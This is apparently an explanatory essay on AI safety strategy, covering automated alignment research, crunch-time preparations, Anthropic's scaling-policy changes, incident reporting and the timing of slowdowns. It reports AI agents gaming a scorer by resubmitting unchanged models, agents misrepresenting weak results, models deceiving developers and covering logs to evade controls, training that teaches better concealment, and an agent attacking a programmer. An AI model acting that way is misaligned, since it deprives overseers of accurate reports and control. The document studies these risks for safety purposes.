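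Suppose that people contribute 10 units and AI systems 990. In the additive model the total is 1,000, and an eleventh human unit raises it by 0.1%. In the multiplicative model the output is 10 × 990, and the same unit raises it by 10%, as it would for any amount of AI labour. With logarithmic returns, the value of the output is

log(H × A) = log H + log A

where *H* is human understanding and *A* is AI labour. An extra unit of *H* is worth the same whatever the size of *A*, so the discount for being overtaken disappears completely.

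Few people would defend either model on its own, and the right mixture probably depends on the task. One reader of the post got good results from language models only on subjects they almost knew already, because they could then tell a correct answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first. This fits the multiplicative model and suggests that a supervisor who understands too little may get worse results with AI than without it.

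Another reader doubted that expert supervision would remain the bottleneck for long. A researcher who wants AI to solve a particular problem can study that problem now, to supervise the AI better, or can work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking work that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. The reader expected better oversight to help more, because it would let people use more capable models without accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, and would help with every other problem too. Someone objected that nobody can measure that risk scientifically, so holding it constant has no clear meaning. The reader answered that a company's safety team could at least ask whether one plan for using a model worried them as much as another.

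This reader recommended three kinds of work before crunch time. The first is oversight, which people need in order to use AI researchers safely. The second is work that AI will struggle to speed up, such as policy and research on basic concepts. The third is spending a few years turning a hard-to-automate problem into one that AI could help with, by stating it precisely enough for machines to search for a solution. If this succeeds, AI labour can do far more on the problem afterwards, an effect that neither model includes.

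A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* described a smaller version of the same benefit. The commenter compared automating research to hiring, which is easier for people who know how to do the job themselves. On this view, somebody should do a little work even on questions that can be deferred, so that people will recognise a good answer when an AI system produces one.

### Byrnes's objections to waiting for the endgame

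In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that some safety work has to wait until developers are working with powerful AI that could get out of control. For example, nobody can look for bugs in source code that doesn't exist yet. But he thinks people draw two bad conclusions from this.

One argument is that AI should arrive as soon as possible so that automated safety research can begin. Byrnes replies that hurrying has roughly the same effect as putting every safety researcher into hibernation for several years and then waking them up, and that they would do better to work during those years and continue afterwards. A commenter suggested that an earlier start might still help because a larger share of automated research might go to alignment. If three companies had the best AI systems and one of them cared mainly about safety, that share might be about a third, but it might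 fall to an eighth after two more large companies and three start-ups caught up. The example leaves out the human research that would be lost by starting earlier, and it assumes that pre-AGI systems can do useful alignment research.

The other conclusion is that later researchers will know more about the systems, so resources should go to them instead. Byrnes accepts the premise but thinks they will be worse off in other ways:

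- They will have little time, because someone less careful may release a dangerous system first.
- Because of serial depth, new concepts and supporting software can take years to develop, however many people work on them.
- Counterintuitive ideas spread slowly. The theory of evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance partly because the holdouts died.
- A field that hires very quickly has to take on people who know less and need training.
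- Early safety findings can influence which kind of AI companies choose to build. By the endgame, a different approach could hardly catch up.
- Seeing a dangerous behaviour doesn't tell anyone how to remove it. Researchers who train a system to stop deceiving them may only make it better at avoiding detection, and the real solution may be to start again with a different design, for which there will be no time.

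Most of these objections concern human workers, and AI labour weakens some of them. A company that can copy its best AI researcher doesn't have to lower its hiring standards, and AI systems that work faster than people can finish a sequence of steps sooner. But faster research doesn't make legislators or rival scientists change their minds sooner, or make a company abandon a design it has nearly finished. The objections about persuasion and early design choices therefore remain strong even if AI does almost all the research. The strength of the objection about slow conceptual work depends on how good AI becomes at forming new concepts, which Byrnes could not have tested in 2023.

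### What automated researchers could do in 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how much research AI agents can do on their own. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model's general ability.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked the model to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model on one processor, and shared the results with each other. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect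 score each method closed. It averaged the results over three to five tests in a way that gave a method zero if it failed to improve even one of them. Agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the agents had no information about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always appeared in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

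For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas in total for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

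The team also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance did not multiply the agents' results here, which is what the additive model would predict. However, human understanding still affected the results, because people had already chosen the faults and the tests. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, their methods did not generalise.

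A smaller experiment came closer to Cotra's plan, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was working towards that same audit, so the score is only weak evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

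The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as best involved cheating. However, these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Cotra worries about systems that would.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that has no automatic score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then judged the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

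The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected broken environments to stop them. The agents' judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as important findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

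Repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, except that this agent ran out of money in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. They also had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work. The agents' failures are therefore good evidence of what AI could do in mid-2026, but weak evidence of what it will be able to do in 2028.

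The two results suggest that improving a model's score on a known fault can already reasonably be left to AI, and a researcher who spends a year on it now runs a high risk of being overtaken. Choosing a good question, designing a fair test and noticing that an approach has failed are safer uses of a researcher's year while the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found persist. Those weaknesses might not last, because if AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train AI to do better research. The study couldn't establish whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

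Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), writing for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They explain why this difference could matter more as AI improves. The danger is greatest in fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically wrong, such as inferring from tests on weaker models that a much stronger one is safe. AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. These mistakes can happen without sabotage, so a control technique that catches hostile systems could still miss them.

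Errors can also enter when people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose that three tests each have a 10% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three clear it is 0.1%, but if they share a flawed assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared flaws than human research, because many of the researchers would be copies of one model. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here the first sign of one might be a dangerous system already in use. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI reliable at this kind of judgement. One is to train it on easier tasks and predict how well its skills will carry over to harder ones, and the other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Existing methods for breaking judgements into parts have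 no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. If people leave that problem to AI systems, they will have to judge the proposed solution without a good way to combine such evidence.

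## What has to be ready before the last phase begins?

A correct answer from an AI system helps only if people can act on it in time. The system might design a better face mask in an afternoon, but a factory still has to make the masks. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra therefore advises starting now on whatever takes a long time to set up.

### Preparations that more thinking cannot speed up

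Physical defences need lead time mostly for construction and manufacturing. One of Cotra's colleagues has a plan to scale up the detection of new pathogens, the supply of medical countermeasures, and the manufacture of protective equipment and cleanrooms. Robots could eventually do much of this, though perhaps not soon enough. Cotra expects AI that beats the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s, and thinks it might need another year or two to control enough machinery to build more of itself. If her window lasts twelve months, as she assumes by default, construction will be slow for most of it, even with plenty of good designs available throughout. Disease monitoring has a further delay, because staff can't recognise an unusual signal until they have a record of normal ones.

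Coalitions form only as fast as people can get used to an idea and agree on it. AI might work out which agreement between the United States and China would benefit both and how to enforce it, but people from both countries would still have to think of asking for one, meet, decide and ratify the result. A treaty could slow AI and turn much of its labour to protective work, but Cotra expects it to take years before officials see that as an ordinary option.

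Laws take time to draft, pass and bring into force. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main AI safety rules in China, Europe and the United States. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect about three months later. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect only in January 2027, a delay that alone is as long as Cotra's default window. Legislators could move faster in an emergency, but only if someone had already written a workable bill.

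Enforcing a law takes trained people. If a government required AI companies to use half their computing power for safety, inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing. Cotra thinks this would take regulators with far more technical expertise than governments have now. She also worries that officials could end up with much slower tools than the companies they supervise, because procurement rules make it harder for governments to adopt AI.

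Secure facilities depend on engineering that nobody has finished. To prevent the theft of a dangerous model, a company has to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. The research organisation RAND has defined a standard, SL5, for stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. In announcing its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that RAND calls this standard "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies. That help depends on trust between companies and governments, which comes from a history of keeping each other's secrets that AI labour can't supply at short notice.

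Cotra discusses several problems with information sharing that would have to be settled first. Companies don't want to reveal embarrassing incidents or valuable research, and a government office with 10 or 50 staff might struggle to interpret what it received. A third party could publish anonymous totals for the whole industry, but there are so few leading companies that readers could guess which was which.

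Funders need to prepare too. When Cotra gave the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid human salaries, and she expected that within a few years it might do more good buying AI labour. By then, the best models might also be unavailable to outsiders or very expensive. A funder can partly protect itself by buying chips, or shares in companies that make them, before prices rise. Grants at Open Philanthropy also usually started with a fairly junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, a process nobody would trust with a billion-dollar decision.

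### Tyre's case for preparing people

In *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, Tyre takes seriously the claim that most alignment research will happen in the last few years before transformative AI. If that is true, the main task until then is to help whoever will do that research be as effective as possible, and adding to the field's findings is only one way to do so.

Safety researchers also need access to AI companies well before the last phase begins, because a company in a hurry is unlikely to let in strangers. Tyre wants them working at the frontier of AI, in positions where developers will build their findings into the systems they release.

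Tyre expects alignment research to become more experimental. When he wrote the essay in 2021, the research was mostly theoretical, and he gave two reasons. Some researchers feared that fixing visible faults would only push a system towards faults that nobody could see, so they wanted a deep theory first. There were also no powerful systems to experiment on. The second reason would no longer apply in the last phase, when researchers could try many safety methods on systems similar to the ones that matter and build theory from what they observed. Tyre imagined a test environment in which they could quickly swap designs and training methods and inspect the results.

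Some of this now exists. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested worked in roughly such an environment. A researcher who wants to be useful in crunch time can therefore practise the work now, which was hardly possible in 2021. Cotra similarly recommends that organisations keep testing how much of their own work AI can do, so that they notice when it becomes worth a large investment. A team that hasn't learned to direct AI research agents before an emergency will have to spend part of the emergency learning. But the training only helps people who have access to the models, and outsiders may find access harder to get than training.

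### Promises made early about acting late

A developer can't sensibly adopt every safeguard years before a dangerous model exists, because it doesn't know what the model will be able to do. But once the model is finished and rivals are close behind, the developer has strong reasons to delay the safeguards. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises in advance to take a specific safety measure if a specific capability or event appears. This is meant to let it wait for evidence without having to decide everything under pressure.

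Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this principle in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. It grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, describing levels 2 and 3 in detail and leaving level 4 and above mostly blank until it knew more. PC Gamer quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

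The promise had effects while it was practical to keep. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content, and it activated the full set of protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. In February 2026, before the harder levels applied, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed the change to Business Insider and cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

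Anthropic gives three reasons. First, it couldn't determine how high the risk was. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help, but governments acted slowly and attention moved to competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards, such as SL5, might be impossible for one company to put in place.

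Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress on them. Anthropic must also report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases.

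Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics see it as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accepts that the old policy produced somewhat stronger safeguards and influenced the laws in California and New York, but argues that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it considers reasonable. thezvi adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

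In its defence, the company had always said in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It could also have kept the pledge in name by defining level 4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Still, the critics have the stronger argument about planning. Others can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw once it sees what keeping it would require, and nobody outside the company could have stopped the change.

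Anthropic still makes a narrower pledge about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying development if necessary.

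These conditions would apply at about the time Cotra's window opens, and her forecast suggests that neither would be met. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other then, so none would have a significant lead, and one careless competitor would be enough for the second condition to fail. Anthropic would then be free to continue. It could also stop, as it made explicit in April 2026, and both it and OpenAI paused some work later that year. The company's leaders at the time would mostly decide whether to pause in crunch time, and if-then commitments were supposed to avoid leaving that decision to them.

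Even the "if" in an if-then commitment has been hard to define. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much. Anthropic says it has been difficult to find a measurable definition of when dramatic self-improvement starts.

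Promises about AI labour are vaguer still, although Cotra's plan to redirect it depends on them. In his summary of the Cotra interview, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Wiblin says that no major company had committed to a figure for how much it would redirect. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour for when AI automates research. These tasks are specific, but a company could complete them with almost any share of its AI labour.

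Cotra doubts that a large company can abruptly change what most of its AI systems work on. She would prefer the share of AI work devoted to safety to rise steadily as AI improves, with honest reports of how much human labour, AI labour and computing power go to each purpose. Wiblin suggested a contract committing every company to devote half its computing power to safety, so that none lost ground. Cotra thought this would conflict with antitrust law, which bars some agreements between competitors. Legislators would also have to settle any exemption beforehand.

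In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Under a capability threshold, work can continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. Requiring a safety case would instead stop work until the developer shows that the model is safe enough. That would help with the ambiguity Anthropic describes, because inconclusive tests would no longer count in favour of continuing. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards. But it admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks third parties should judge them. Those third parties would need training and authority before the first difficult case.

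### Reporting an incident in time

Some emergency procedures already exist. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the law, allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers who follow the code must also define at least one level of risk that their current models have not reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. Of these measures, the estimate gives authorities the most time to prepare, because the reporting deadlines start only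 after something has happened.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity and cover every stage from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and recommend that regulators require developers to adopt if-then policies for catastrophic risks.

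A reporting duty works only if its definitions fit the incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and applies them to ten cases. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the rules. If so, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. The World Health Organization similarly requires even a single case of smallpox to be reported. For other incidents, the assessor looks for related cases, judges how severe the harm is, and asks whether it is spreading across borders, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness. The outcome can be "escalate",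 which means that countries need to coordinate, or "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
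| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot; AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written propaganda | Escalate |
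| A Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked better for sudden, severe incidents with a clear chain of causes than for harms that build up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image was severe enough to escalate. Grouping the images solved that problem, but they still scored no higher than level 3 out of 5 in any category of harm, and escalation required level 4. The same happened with psychological harm from chatbots. Both results therefore depended on the assessors' judgement that the total harm was worse than its parts. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and that ten incidents can't cover every kind of risk.

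The assessors discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but investigators may need weeks to establish a cause. If AI progress becomes several times faster in crunch time, a test that requires confirmation of AI's role first could exclude an early sign of danger before the investigation ends.

Existing laws have a more serious gap. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as counting stolen model weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and the EU's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires harm. A developer may see the theft, but the harm would happen elsewhere, possibly months later. SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't depend on confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Cotra wants companies to disclose similar behavior, such as a model lying about something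 important and covering up the logs. The law still depends on the developer to notice and report the deception, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them.

Continuous harms need a different trigger for escalation. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule to escalate whenever such harm exists would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some losses from fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. For AI, authorities would need agreed definitions of harm and a long record of normal levels, probably from several developers. They would have to start collecting this data well before they needed it.

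## Is slowing AI worth more late than early?

Slowing AI down is one way to get more time for preparations that can't be rushed. But the people who could slow it might manage to do so only once, or only for a few months, so they would have to decide whether a slowdown would do more good now or shortly before dangerous systems come into use.

### What an extra month buys

Slowing AI gives researchers time to do more safety work, governments time to respond, and company leaders and officials time to form more accurate views of the danger. It also lets the field grow, and this benefit is larger early because people who join sooner can train others. Most of the other benefits are larger later, when developers and researchers have the real system to work on, so many people in AI safety think a month gained shortly before transformative AI is worth more than a month gained now.

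One rough estimate of the difference comes from a dispute about speeding AI up. The AI safety company Conjecture said in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad if AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. A commenter called Paul thought speeding AI up does less harm than it seems to, according to a reader who quotes him in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, an online discussion of OpenAI's plans.

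Suppose that AI becomes impressive a year sooner than it would have. Transformative AI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because investors still need time to raise their spending, and companies still have to improve the hardware and build products. People lose a year with today's systems and get back half a year with the stronger systems that come later. If later years are worth twice as much, the two cancel out:

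1 year lost now × 1 = 0.5 years regained later × 2

The same calculation counts against some early pauses. If developers stop for a year and then make up half of it by moving faster, transformative AI still comes six months later. But people have gained a year now and lost half a year near the end, which leaves them no better off if late time is worth twice as much as early time. Paul thought most of the safety community's work was worth at least ten times less than work done closer to a catastrophe, though the average difference might be smaller. At a ratio of ten, an early pause does harm if developers later make up more than a tenth of it. Paul still didn't recommend speeding AI up, and thought progress had probably been harmful on balance since about the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

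These numbers are guesses, and how much developers make up depends on what the pause stops. If AI research stops while chip factories keep running, developers come back to a large stock of unused computing power (a compute overhang) and can progress very quickly. If the factories stop too, developers have much less of this stock to help them catch up. In OpenAI's 2023 roadmap, Sam Altman gave the overhang as a reason to prefer that AGI come soon and then improve slowly, though he also expected that developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures". A reader pointed out that Altman's later fundraising for chip manufacturing would increase the overhang.

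### A lead can be spent only once

Slowing AI now usually doesn't use up the chance to slow it later. If a government limits dangerous training runs this year, it will probably find a similar limit easier to impose in three years, because it will already have the definitions and the staff. Early and late slowdowns can compete for people's time, since a campaigner who spends a year on an immediate moratorium isn't preparing a later one. They can also compete for a developer's lead over its rivals, but rarely for anything else.

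A developer that is nine months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for nine months to make its best model safer and still finish first. It can use those nine months now or near the end, but not both. Laws can also use up the lead by accident. For example, a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would stop whoever had reached that limit and let everyone else catch up.

Suppose the ban lasts a year, the leader is already at the limit, and its rival is nine months behind. The leader loses twelve months of progress, while the rival keeps working for nine months until it reaches the limit and loses only three. The two are level when the ban ends, so the leader can no longer pause without falling behind when a dangerous model is ready. The world has gained twelve months of delay early and lost up to nine months of delay late. If a late month is worth twice as much as an early one,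 the gain is worth 12 early months and the loss up to 18.

The ban causes this loss only if the leader would have used its nine months for safety. If the chance of that is below two-thirds at a ratio of two, or below about 13% at a ratio of ten, the ban does more good than harm. The size of the lead matters even more. Cotra expects the leading companies to be about a month apart when AI research becomes automated. With a one-month lead, the ban loses at most 2 units at the lower ratio and 10 at the higher one, both less than the 12 it gains. The risk of wasting a lead is therefore a strong objection to early limits only if the leader has a long lead and would use it for safety.

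Governments can also slow AI without shortening the lead. Making computing power more expensive slows all developers by roughly the same amount. Limiting the spread of ideas between companies slows the followers more than the leader, which lengthens the lead. A longer lead makes it easier for the leading companies to coordinate, since fewer of them have to agree.

### Where the safety tax peaks

"Near the end" is a vague target for a delay, because AI will keep improving after it first matches people. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, tries to identify the most dangerous period. The safety tax is how much people have to invest in safety, relative to what they invest in making AI more powerful, to stay safe. It changes as AI improves, and Cotton-Barratt thinks it peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

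He expects the tax to be low for early AGI, at least if the danger is an existential catastrophe. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent base of power. They could hardly run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because that takes so much computing power and organisation. They might try to influence their own developer from inside, but the developer would be looking for this and control the hardware.

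The tax should have fallen again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the general theory of making stronger ones safe, and people will know better which designs are dangerous. Between these two points, AI may automate some fields of research long before others. Capability research may well be automated first, because its progress is easier to measure than progress in safety, and the need for safety work could then exceed the supply.

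AI also differs from most dangerous technologies because earlier versions can change what people can do about later ones. If earlier AI speeds up safety research or helps rivals reach agreements before the tax peaks, people will be better able to bear it.

The best time for a developer to slow down depends on when the risk peaks. If early AGI is the most dangerous stage, a developer should use its whole lead as soon as it has such a system. If Cotton-Barratt is right that the risk peaks later, a developer that does this could reach the more dangerous stage with no lead left. Pausing at early AGI could still be the best use of the lead, but mainly because the systems available then can do safety research for the next stage while people can still control them. If the developer waited until the peak to pause, its system might already be too capable to contain.

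Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and Will Aldred, who commented on it, doubted the downward half of the curve. Aldred saw perhaps a 30 or 40% chance that superintelligence will be good at philosophy by default, partly because AI learns fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong. Cotton-Barratt replied that making stronger AI safe requires only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can yet test. If AI turns out to be bad at that too, the tax might stay high, and a delay of a few months at the supposed peak would not get anyone past the danger. Cotton-Barratt would also keep up safety work on early AGI, because that danger comes first and nobody can deal with it afterwards.

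### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If success extended remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

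People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, though some of them will die in the meantime. Let *P* be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting a little longer is worth it as long as

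r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the risk that waiting removes. The right side is the chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well, minus the small risk of death that would remain after it. The first three columns of waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last follows from the inequality.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Stop waiting once the risk is down to |
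|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Long waits make sense in this model only if the risk starts high and falls slowly, but not too slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait provides most of the benefit. If it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait while the risk barely changes, so the best choice in the model is to launch even with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

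Some of these results depend heavily on how people value the future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years when people discount the future by 3% a year. It returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to about four years if people also dislike gambling with their lives. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

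Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work always proceeds at the same pace. During Phase 1, before anyone has a system that could be launched as AGI, researchers have only weaker systems to study and make moderate progress. Phase 2 starts when such a system exists, and he divides it into four parts:

- **2a**, lasting weeks to months, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them, and progress is very rapid.
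- **2b**, lasting about a year, when progress is still fast but the easiest problems are gone.
- **2c**, lasting several years, when progress is about as slow as in Phase 1.
- **2d**, with no fixed end, when only basic research is left and progress is very slow.

An example with invented rates shows why this favours a short, late pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when Phase 2 starts, then falls at 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year, 10% a year for the next five years, and 1% a year after that. The risk is about 11% after three months and 5.6% after 15 months. Once it is falling at 10% a year, waiting is worth it only if the risk is above 19%, so people should launch after 15 months. They should wait three months if the risk starts at 5%, and three years if it starts at 80%. Most of Bostrom's own scenarios also favour pauses of months or a few years.

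At the same rates, a month of work can be worth much more late than early. With the risk at 20%, a month at the Phase 1 rate of 10% a year removes less than 0.2 percentage points, while a month in Phase 2a removes about 3.5, some twenty times as much. When the decision-maker also controls Phase 1, Bostrom finds that it is often best to hurry through it and then stop ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

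Bostrom assumes a burst of progress in Phase 2a, with good reasons but no data. The experiments by Chen and colleagues make it more plausible for known faults, but those by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that progress could be much slower on problems where nobody can score the answer. If the burst is small, a late month of delay is worth little more than an early one.

In another version, nobody knows how risky the system is, but researchers can learn more about the risk by running tests that dangerous systems usually fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date. Bostrom adds that tests are only useful if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

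### What changes when future people count

All of this counts only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and sets aside the impersonal one, which also counts people who may never exist if humanity dies out. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how much depends on this choice. It argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because faster progress might save billions of lives but the future could hold more than 10²³ lives. This summary of the paper comes from *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which disputes its conclusion.

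On the impersonal view, deaths from old age are still bad, but they are no longer a reason to risk extinction. The main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, another invented figure, and that only survival counts. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait lengthens from eight months to about 29 years. In the example with four rates, the pause lengthens from 15 months to more than six years.

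On this view, an extra month is still worth more late than early, because safety work goes faster once the real system exists. But there is no longer much reason to hurry through Phase 1. The advice to move quickly at first comes mostly from the moral assumption, while the advice to pause near the end comes from the assumption about safety progress.

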